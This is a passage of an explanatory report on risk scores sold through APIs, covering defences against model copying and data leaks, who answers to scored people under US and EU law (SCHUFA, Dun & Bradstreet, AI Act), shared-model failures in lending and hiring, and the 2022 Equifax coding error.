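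A seller of risk scores has much less room to alter its answers than a seller of language-model access, because a question often has several good answers but an applicant has only one correct score. If a lender refuses anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of default, and the seller wrongly suspects it of copying the model, raising an applicant's score from 9.5 to 10.5 percent loses that person a loan. Even if the lender is copying the model, some of its queries probably concern genuine applicants. Similarly, a falsely low fraud score could lead a shop to ship goods for a fraudulent order.

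Very small changes to the scores would harm few people but would hardly affect the copy. If the seller moves the scores in the three-query example by up to one percentage point, the recovered weight of 2 is off by at most about 0.11. Changes large enough to ruin the copy would also change many decisions. A seller confident enough to falsify scores can instead refuse the queries or suspend the account, which the client can then dispute.

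Invented orders are an exception. If a client marks an order as a test, the seller can return a fixed dummy score that reveals nothing about the model. However, someone trying to copy the model could leave the mark off.

### Proving theft afterwards

A watermark is a hidden pattern that helps the seller recognise a copy. One kind uses a trigger set, a secret list of inputs that the seller trains the model to answer in unusual ways. If a rival's model gives the same unusual answers, that model was probably copied from the seller's. A seller of fraud scores could use impossible orders as triggers, so that no real customer receives a wrong score.

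Triggers require a model complex enough to hold them. The camera shop's model has only four numbers, which is too few to encode secret exceptions. Even if the original model is large enough, a surrogate may never learn the triggers if the copier doesn't query anything like them.

Language models can carry a watermark in their choice of words. *Caliber* cites evidence that such watermarks can survive distillation, but that paraphrasing the text can erase them. Someone copying a model that produces risk scores could erase a pattern hidden in the last decimal places by rounding the scores.

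An ownership test looks for evidence that a suspect model learned from the seller's training data. Dataset inference, for example, tests whether the model is more confident, on average, about the seller's training records than about similar new ones. The difference may be too small to show whether one person's record was used, but it can become strong evidence over thousands of records. Similar predictions are not enough to prove copying, because two fraud-detection models developed independently will agree on most orders.

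These tests have almost no effect on honest clients, but they don't prevent copying, and the seller needs access to the suspect model to run them. They may therefore help against a competitor that sells a copy, but not against a shop that uses one only for its own orders, because the seller can't test it.

### Protecting the training data

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a model. A common way to achieve it is to cap each record's influence during training and add random noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε (epsilon). For any possible result of training,

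probability with the person's record ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same holds with the two reversed.

A claim that a model is differentially private means little without the value of ε. In the earlier case of Daniel, the former addiction patient, the model's answer was 140 times as likely if his record was in the training data, which raised the insurer's suspicion from 10 to 94 percent. With ε = 1, no answer could be more than 2.7 times as likely, so the suspicion could rise to 23 percent at most. With ε = 5, the limit is 148 times, so the suspicion could still have risen to 94 percent.

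The noise added by differential privacy reduces accuracy most where there are few records. Suppose a model uses the number of patients at a clinic who returned to hospital. A standard way to protect that count with ε = 1 changes it by about one patient on average. At a clinic where 10 of 20 patients returned, counting one more raises the rate from 50 to 55 percent. At a clinic where 10,000 of 20,000 returned, the effect is negligible. People in small groups therefore get less reliable scores.

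Differential privacy does not prevent copying, because it protects individual records rather than the formula. If the noise changed the weights in the three-query example to 1.9 and −1.1, three queries would recover those weights. Differential privacy also does not stop an attacker from using general patterns to guess whether someone smokes.

A seller can reduce the risk more cheaply by choosing a simpler model, such as one with shallower trees and more training cases in each leaf. This gives no formal guarantee, but it may be enough for an ordinary credit score with a dozen features.

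### Ordinary controls

NSA and partner agencies (2024) advise organisations that run AI systems to apply traditional IT security as well as defences designed for AI. Basic IT security would have prevented or limited several of the break-ins described earlier.

The most valuable control is a check that a client owns the record it asks for. The seller stores the client's identity with each record and compares it with the caller's identity on every request. This adds one quick look-up, which honest clients don't notice. 700Credit lacked this check, which let the attackers reach other clients' records by guessing reference numbers.

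Long random reference numbers would also have helped, because the attackers could not have guessed them. They are only a second line of defence, since a partner's logs may reveal them. With a limit of 10,000 requests a day, stealing 5.8 million records would have taken at least 19 months, unless the attackers had found more accounts.

Short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak. The client uses a well-guarded secret to obtain a temporary key, which might expire after an hour, and sends that with its requests instead of a permanent key. Someone who finds yesterday's key in a log can't use it. An intruder who remains inside the client's system can keep requesting new keys, so the seller also needs to be able to cancel the client's access. In the 700Credit case, more than three months passed between the break-in at the partner and the first guesses. Replacing the stolen credentials each month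 would have shut the attackers out unless they could steal the new ones.

Separating clients means giving each shop its own key, query limit and records, even if it connects through an integration partner. The seller can then block one shop without cutting off the rest. But the partner has more keys to manage, and someone who breaks into the partner's systems may still steal them all.

The seller can cap each client's influence on training. This is better than separating clients completely, because they benefit from each other's reports. In the earlier poisoning example, one client's 1,000 false reports cut the lens order's score from 27 to 15. If the seller had limited any client to a tenth of the weight for orders of that kind, the score would have fallen only to about 25, and a shop that reviews orders above 20 would still have checked the order. However, the cap slows the model's response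 when one large client is the first to see a new kind of fraud, and a dishonest client could get round the cap by opening more accounts.

Input checks, such as whether a loan's monthly payment matches its other terms, stop careless attempts at evasion but not those whose false details are consistent. Facts that the applicant can't edit, such as a credit bureau's payment records, give stronger protection but cost money to obtain.

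| Defence | Attack it hinders | How an attacker may get round it | What honest clients lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded scores | Copying, slightly | Chooses more informative queries | Very little |
| Categories instead of scores | Copying of simple models | Sends more queries | Control over their cut-offs |
| Query limits | Copying of complicated models, mass look-ups, running up costs | Uses more accounts or more time | Room for unusually busy days |
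| Traffic detection | Copying that needs many queries | Splits the queries, or buys honest users' logs | Time spent on false alarms |
| Altered answers | Copying, mainly of language models | Averages answers or tests their quality | Accurate answers, when wrongly suspected |
| Watermarks and ownership tests | Sale of a copied model | Removes the mark or keeps the copy private | Very little |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | Guesses from general patterns instead | Accuracy, especially for small groups |
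| Cap on each client's reports | Poisoning | Opens more accounts | A quick response to new fraud |
| Input checks and records the applicant can't edit | Evasion | Keeps the false details consistent | Extra data costs, and some applications rejected for typing errors |
| Record ownership checks | Theft of other clients' records | Steals those clients' keys too | Almost nothing |
| Short-lived keys | Use of leaked keys | Stays inside the client's system | Some set-up work |
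| Separate keys and limits | Misuse hidden in a partner's traffic | Breaks into the partner and takes every key | More keys to manage |

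## Who answers to the person who was scored?

Suppose a bank refuses Anna a loan because a credit bureau gave her a score of 640 and the bank's cut-off is 660. If she complains, the bureau can truthfully reply that it refused nobody, and the bank that it didn't compute the score and doesn't know the weights behind it. American law even requires the bank to state in its refusal letter that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it.

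### The United States: separate duties for seller and client

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which ChoicePoint allegedly broke, covers companies that supply reports on consumers and the firms that use those reports. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also a federal law, prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals.

| Duty | Who owes it | Statute |
|---|---|---|
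| Follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible | Seller, if it is a consumer reporting agency | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Investigate a disputed entry for free, usually within 30 days, and delete it if nobody can verify it | Seller, with the firm that reported the entry | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Tell a refused person which agency supplied the report, and how to get a free copy and dispute it | Client | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
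| Give a refused borrower the credit score used and up to four main factors (five if recent credit enquiries counted) | Client | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| Give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or tell the applicant how to ask for them, within 30 days of a complete application | Client | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |

When the rules require a lender to explain a decision to an applicant, the lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It has to name the factors behind the score, so a lender that relies on a bought score needs the seller's reason codes.

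These duties help most when a record is wrong. If Anna's file lists someone else's unpaid debt, the bureau has to remove it, and her next score should be higher. If every entry is correct but the model overrates the risk of people like her, she has little to dispute, because the duty to investigate covers the information in her file and not the formula. Most federal courts have also held that consumers can't sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over a missing refusal notice, which leaves public agencies to enforce that duty.

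### Which sellers the American rules cover

A consumer reporting agency is a company that, for a fee, regularly collects or evaluates information about consumers to supply consumer reports to others. A report counts as a consumer report if it bears on matters such as someone's creditworthiness, character or way of life, and the client uses it, or is expected by the seller to use it, to judge eligibility for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. A seller can therefore fall outside the definition in several ways.

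The company that sells a predictive model may supply only software. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), a couple complained that Fannie Mae's underwriting program had wrongly treated an earlier sale of their home as a foreclosure. A federal appeal court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had provided a tool and the lenders had used it to evaluate borrowers. The same reasoning seems to help FICO, which supplies the bureaus with an algorithm.

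A seller may also forbid the uses that the Act covers. Thomson Reuters sold a search database on condition that clients did not use it to make decisions about jobs or credit. A state agency used it to vet a job applicant, and the search wrongly reported a theft conviction. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), another appeal court held that the company was not a consumer reporting agency, because it had not intended to supply consumer reports. A person harmed by a forbidden use may therefore have fewer rights against the seller than if the seller had allowed that use.

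Sellers of fraud scores can argue that they judge an order, not a person's eligibility for anything, so the camera shop's customer would probably have no right to see or dispute the score. But the distinction is not clear. The FTC treats companies that tell shops whether to accept a customer's cheque as consumer reporting agencies, and in 2013 it obtained a $3.5 million penalty from one of them, Certegy. Refusing a card payment because of a fraud score is not very different. The Act protects only individuals, so it does not cover a business that gets a bad score.

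The Fair Credit Reporting Act usually covers tenant-screening companies, but it entitles a refused tenant to less information than a refused borrower. It requires disclosure of a credit score only if the score predicts behaviour on loans, and it lets an agency leave other risk scores out of the file it shows to a consumer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to give reasons for a refusal, but this generally doesn't help tenants because an ordinary lease is not usually credit.

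In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat. She had a good reference from her landlord of 17 years and a voucher that would have paid part of the rent. The management company refused her after SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a low score. When she sent evidence that she paid her rent on time, the management company replied that it accepted no appeals and couldn't override the result.

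Louis and others sued SafeRent for discrimination under housing law. They argued that its score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by relying on credit history and ignoring housing vouchers. SafeRent objected that it did not make housing decisions. In 2023 the judge let the main claims against it proceed, and in 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless an outside expert validated the score.

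A settlement binds only the parties to it, and the judge decided only that the claims were strong enough to proceed. The claims depended on the score's unequal effect rather than on intent to discriminate. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority, so future tenants may have to bring them without the government's help.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

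In Europe, judges have moved part of the client's responsibility to the seller. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

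The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender alone had made such a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the fuller explanation that the GDPR requires for it.

The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, which SCHUFA produced automatically. As for its effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it.

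The CJEU supported this reading by noting that the person scored could otherwise be left without an explanation. If scoring were only a preparatory step, the bureau wouldn't owe one, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to contest the decision, give their own view and have a human review it. German law had a provision on scoring, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was adequate, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

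In February 2026 German legislators were working on a replacement. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, welcomed the aim but said the draft would not bring legal certainty. It particularly objected to a blanket ban on using address data.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observed that the judgment rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. This is awkward for the seller, because one client may refuse everyone who scores below 660 while another treats the same score as one of ten considerations. The seller has then made an automated decision about the first client's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, although it did the same work for both and may not know either client's cut-off.

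### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what a seller must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

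An Austrian court held in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to demand more. A second court then asked an expert what CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after her own.

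For a simple scorecard, that list comes close to the whole model. The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, because most people couldn't understand either. It might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

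The judges did not make the seller hand over its formula, and their reason was that a formula explains too little, not that it is secret. They addressed secrecy separately. If a seller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this, because a national law can't fix the result of the weighing in advance.

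### What courts have done since

German courts disagreed for almost three years about how a consumer could prove that a client had drawn strongly on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Bamberg was willing to infer this from banks' letters and from the way businesses use scores. Appeal courts were stricter, and OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) required more than a possibility of influence.

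OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) went further and, according to its published summary, limited Article 22 to automated decisions that take legal effect directly, without a third party making its own decision. That is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, in which a bank received the score and then issued the refusal.

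Courts also differed on secrecy. The regional court LG München II (2025) accepted that a bureau could rely on trade secrecy to protect its algorithm. By contrast, PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the administrative court that had referred OQ's case ruled that SCHUFA had to give an individual explanation of a score of 85.96 percent, after which a lender had rejected the consumer's application.

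Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), ruled on four SCHUFA cases on October 21, 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent a man a table of every score it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with risk ratings for groups of data such as earlier payment problems and the length of his credit history. The scores sent to one bank put his estimated probability of meeting his obligations at anywhere from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and SCHUFA did not explain the variation in its letter.

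The BGH made such cases easier to prove. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), a consumer now has to show only that a company received the score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked for too much proof. The judges also rejected a blanket appeal to trade secrecy and expected SCHUFA to explain how it weighs each type of data.

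SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now. The BGH set aside the earlier judgments and sent all four cases back to the appeal court in Dresden, which has to decide whether each claimant qualifies and what SCHUFA must disclose to them. If they qualify, the tables from 2023 were not enough. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thinks the ruling makes it harder for consumers to succeed, while Pfitzer thinks it makes the burden of proof much lighter. Both have a point, because the presumption helps only people whom a company has turned away.

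Someone who wants to understand a poor score before applying for a mortgage may therefore have to apply and be refused first. The lawyer Beata Hubrig titled her commentary on this *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), "transparency only once it hurts". She warns against dismissing the rulings as out of date just because SCHUFA is replacing the model they concerned. Austria's highest administrative court also ties the right to an explanation to an Article 22 decision. In VwGH (2026), it repeated that a score counts as such a decision when it largely guides what the client does.

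### New duties for lenders and sellers

Two newer EU laws put more of the duty to explain back on the client. One is a consumer credit directive that member states had to apply from November 20, 2026. When a lender assesses a borrower's creditworthiness automatically, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation, including the logic involved, and can have a person at the lender review the assessment. Anna could therefore go to her bank without first proving how much the score had mattered.

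The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it. For models sold through APIs, these are normally the seller and the client. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

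From then on, a seller will have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and tell clients how accurate it is and how to interpret its output. The seller must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and must protect it against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. For credit scores, the law will therefore require some of the defences described in the previous section. The seller normally certifies its own compliance.

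The client will have to follow the seller's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Before first using the system, the client must assess how it might affect people's fundamental rights. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the client to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them that right.

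The judges in OQ's case were worried that the bank lacked the information to explain the score, so they made the bureau answer to the borrower. The AI Act addresses this gap differently, by making the seller inform the bank, which then answers to the borrower. Whether that works will depend on whether the seller's instructions reveal enough for the bank to give the borrower a reason.

The Act also has gaps. Most of these duties do not apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. The high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and car insurance is not on the list of high-risk uses. A European customer whose lens order fails a fraud check could ask what data the shop and the seller hold, but would probably struggle to show that being refused a lens is as significant as being refused a loan.

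### Explaining a score without giving the model away

Sellers have reasonable grounds for keeping weights secret. A rival that learned them could offer the same score without paying for the research. The BGH protected SCHUFA's formula and weights in 2014 (Blasek, 2025). Detailed explanations also make a model easier to copy and game. Sellers can also argue that most borrowers would learn nothing from a formula.

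Secrecy makes mistakes almost impossible for the scored person to find, which makes the right to contest a decision of little use to them. The information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, so she could not have used it to challenge her rating. The man whose probability varied tenfold at the same bank couldn't tell whether SCHUFA had used wrong data, a different model for each request, or something else. Secret weights can also hide a factor that the seller has no right to use.

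A person who was scored needs less information than a rival trying to copy the model, though. Suppose the bureau tells Anna that her card balance is 85 percent of her limit, and that below 50 percent her score would have been 675 instead of 640. She can check the balance, correct it if it is wrong, or pay some of it off. A rival reading the same letter learns only that moving between two ranges of one feature is worth 35 points, and the twelve-feature scorecard described earlier has 37 unknown numbers.

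A rival could collect explanation letters from many borrowers and reconstruct the scorecard, but it would still have to buy a credit file for every new applicant. Secrecy therefore protects a file-based score less than its sellers suggest. Checking the borrower's identity and sending them the explanation directly is safer than returning it through the API, where a client could request thousands of explanations.

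SCHUFA's own conduct supports this. Blasek describes six scores for different industries, built from more than 250 criteria. The new score uses twelve, and consumers can add up the points themselves. SCHUFA would not have published its weights if it had expected this to ruin it. Members of parliament still argued, in a question to the government that the Bundestag (2026) published, that the new model leaves people dependent on assessments they can hardly follow. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, has also complained about the model's transparency.

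Sellers have a much stronger case for withholding explanations of fraud scores. If the seller told the lens buyer that an anonymous connection had multiplied the score by eleven, an honest customer would learn to switch off a privacy tool, but so would a thief, and the seller can't easily tell which one is asking. A review by a person at the shop, who could ask for more proof of identity, would help the honest customer without teaching the thief much about the model.

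Letting an authority or judge see a real secret in private is a sensible compromise, but it is slow. CK won her case over a €10 phone contract in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce the decision. A data protection authority could speed this up by examining a widely used model once and using what it learned in later complaints, though it would still have to weigh each person's interests separately.

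## What happens when many firms rely on one model?

Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid. If the lenders make these mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse such an applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five buy the same score and use the same cut-off, they refuse the same applicants, and the chance rises to one in ten.

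Suppose a million sound applicants each try five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The lenders make 500,000 wrong refusals whether their mistakes are independent or shared. About ten people are left without a loan if the mistakes are independent, compared with 100,000 if all five lenders refuse the same people.

Using different models doesn't make mistakes independent. Suppose five lenders each use their own model, and one sound applicant in ten has a short credit history. Each lender wrongly refuses 55 percent of these people but only 5 percent of other sound applicants. Each lender's average rate of wrongful refusal is still 10 percent, but about one sound applicant in 200 is refused by all five, and almost all of those people have short histories.

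### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if failures were independent. Independent failures therefore give a ratio of 1. For the five lenders, the ratio would be 10,000 with a shared score and about 500 in the short-history example.

In tests on three data sets, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Using the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it. Two credit scores with different formulas may therefore be wrong about the same people if their developers trained them on the same credit bureau's files.

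Services sold through APIs share mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on eleven data sets, with three competing services for each task. The table shows four of the data sets, and its third column gives the product of the three services' error rates.

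| Task and data set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Emotion in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Positive or negative text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Positive or negative text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |

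When the most accurate service got an input wrong, both competitors also got it wrong about half the time. Some inputs may be hard for everyone, and the calculation doesn't correct for that. But Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the faces that all three services got wrong.

When one service improved, it corrected fewer errors than might be expected on inputs that both competitors also got wrong. These inputs made up 27 percent of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10 percent of those it did correct.

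Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

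Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. However, if all 20 had ranked everyone perfectly, they would have chosen the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would have got no interview. Rejection by every employer is therefore evidence of a shared mistake only if the applicant deserved an interview.

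### One seller and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. A model compares their results with those of at least 50 current employees in the job, and pymetrics recommends anyone who scores 0.5 or more. It did not recommend 41.8 percent of applications, and employers typically reject those without human review.

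Different companies shared 42 of the Pymetrics models, so an applicant whom one of these models scored too low at one company would get the same result at any other company using it. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results in applications over the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application made in that time.

Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendations. If each application had an independent 41.8 percent chance of failing, the figure would be about 0.02 percent. This comparison is rough because some positions were more selective than others. In their own simulation, Bommasani and colleagues found that applicants would need 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the outcomes were independent.

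The researchers also looked at an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found that rejections overlapped almost exactly as much as they would if each company had decided independently. This suggests that sharing a seller makes a difference, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because studies of this kind usually send invented applicants of similar quality, which gives employers less reason to agree about them.

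When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person got at least one recommendation. But most applicants had applied for only one position, and the data do not show who would have done the job well.

### How a better model can give worse results

A shared model can also hurt the firms that use it, even if it is more accurate than their own models. Suppose two small lenders can each fund one business loan, and three businesses apply. Loans to the three would earn $10,000, $2,000 and nothing. Each lender's own ranking of the businesses is correct 80 percent of the time and reversed the other 20 percent. The lenders choose in random order, and the second picks whichever of the two remaining businesses it ranks higher.

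With separate rankings, the best business goes without a loan only if both rankings are reversed, which happens 4 percent of the time. The two lenders together earn $10,960 on average. Now suppose a seller offers both lenders the same ranking, which is right 87 percent of the time. If both buy it, the best business goes without one 13 percent of the time, and the lenders' combined earnings fall to an average of $10,700.

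Each lender earns more by buying the shared ranking, whatever the other does. If the other also buys it, a lender earns $5,350 on average with the shared ranking and $5,242 with its own. If the other uses its own, a lender earns $5,942 with the shared ranking and $5,480 with its own. Both lenders therefore buy it, and each earns $5,350 instead of the $5,480 it would earn if both used their own rankings.

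Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen for a broad class of rankings, even without a sudden change in the economy. Two conditions are enough. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

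The loss in the loan example is only 2.4 percent, and a much better shared ranking would remove it. If the seller's ranking were right 95 percent of the time, the lenders would earn a combined $11,500. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics overstate the danger (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or 90, although sharing an algorithm changes which ten.

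This reply works less well for credit. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if each firm accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off, separate algorithms lead to more people being accepted by at least one firm. They consider a fixed cut-off unrealistic for hiring, because it assumes that employers would create more jobs. But a lender with plenty of money can approve everyone who scores above 660, so the example of the five lenders is closer to how credit works. A lender with a fixed budget would be more like an employer.

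Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that separate decision-makers would be independent, because people share prejudices and algorithms share data. Toups and colleagues found some support for this in medicine, where dermatologists tended to get the same images right and wrong, even more than models did. Replacing a shared score would therefore realistically mean using several partly similar ones, which would help fewer people than the figure of one in 100,000 suggests.

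Clients can also reach different decisions from the same score. A bank refused Anna because her score of 640 was below its cut-off of 660. She could still borrow from a lender with a cut-off of 620, though probably at a higher rate. Another lender might give more weight to her income or her record as its customer. These differences help people whose scores are slightly too low, but do little for someone whose score is wrong by 100 points.

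A shared model may be easier to check for discrimination, because one algorithm produces all the results. The pymetrics research supports this, since the researchers could rerun every applicant through the same models. It also shows that a check combining all positions can mislead. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the usual American test of at least 0.80. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6 percent of the positions failed the test for Black applicants.

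A seller could in principle get the benefits of variety by averaging several models into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 job candidates, employers that shared an averaged estimate hired the best people, followed closely by employers with separate estimates. Employers that shared a single, unaveraged estimate did worst. But collecting several datasets and building several models costs more, which reduces the savings from sharing.

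Sharing a model may also affect groups unequally. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that closer agreement between decision-makers makes outcomes more efficient but can increase inequality if they agree more closely about one group than another.

### The Equifax coding error

The clearest case of a shared failure in credit scoring began on March 17, 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated scores for lenders. The quality of the model was not the cause. Many inputs to a score, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of credit enquiries in the past month, depend on the date. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, the new code calculated some of these inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. If the fixed date is a year in the past, an account opened three years ago looks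 two years old.

Equifax then applied FICO's formulas, among others, to the wrong inputs, so some scores were wrong even though the formulas and the underlying credit files had not changed. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its live system. Equifax partly fixed the problem on April 6 and finished on April 8, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024).

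National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites figures that Equifax gave to companies that resell its reports. About 88 percent of mortgage scores from the server were unaffected, just under 9 percent changed by 10 points or less, under 3 percent by 11 to 20 points, and under 1 percent by more than 20.

In a large market, an error that affects a small share of consumers can still affect many people. The CFPB reports that more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) reported that fewer than 300,000 consumers had scores that shifted by 25 points or more, a count that probably includes scores that rose. A 25-point loss would have put someone who should have scored 680 below a cut-off of 660.

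Clients had little chance of noticing the errors. Senator Warren's office cited a big bank where 18 percent of applicants had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points. If that average covers only the affected applicants, the bank's average score across all applicants moved by less than 1.5 points. Equifax first told lenders around May 20, six weeks after the repair, although the Pennsylvania attorney general says the company discovered the error in March. At that stage Equifax was not notifying consumers.

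Using a different formula did not necessarily protect a lender, because Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs directly. The CFPB notes that other companies' scores based on those inputs may have been wrong too. *Equifax error might have harmed or helped mortgage applicants* (The Real Deal, 2022) points out that mortgage lenders normally look at scores from all three bureaus, which gave their borrowers better protection. For example, if a borrower's correct scores are 700, 705 and 710, a lender that uses the middle score would use 705. If Equifax reports 680 instead of 705, the middle score falls by only 5 points, to 700.

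Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) set out how lenders should handle affected mortgages. Fannie Mae would recalculate its fees using the corrected score, but lenders did not have to reconsider their approval decisions. A loan stayed eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum. These rules protected lenders and existing borrowers but could not help applicants whom lenders had refused. By August, interest rates were much higher than when those applicants had applied.

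The financial consequences came more than four years later. The table draws on the Pennsylvania announcement, National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, and ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

| Date | Case | Amount | What it covers |
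|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Pennsylvania | $485,000 | About 51,000 residents whose scores may have fallen |
| January 2025 | New York | $725,000 | About 76,000 residents whose scores fell |
| January 2025 | CFPB | $15 million | The coding error, and failures in handling consumers' disputes |
| August 2026 | Class action | $100 million | About 4 million people with a wrong score or input |

The class settlement has only preliminary approval, and the final hearing is on January 22, 2027. Equifax denies breaking the law. The New York agreement also requires Equifax to update its rules for changing software, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025).

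The $100 million comes to $25 per person before legal fees, although those who claim will get more if others don't. By comparison, paying 5.25 instead of 5 percent interest on a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage costs about $46 more a month. Equifax separately offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their customers' rates, and dozens did so, but borrowers whose lenders never reviewed their loans got nothing from that offer.

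### When the seller's service stops
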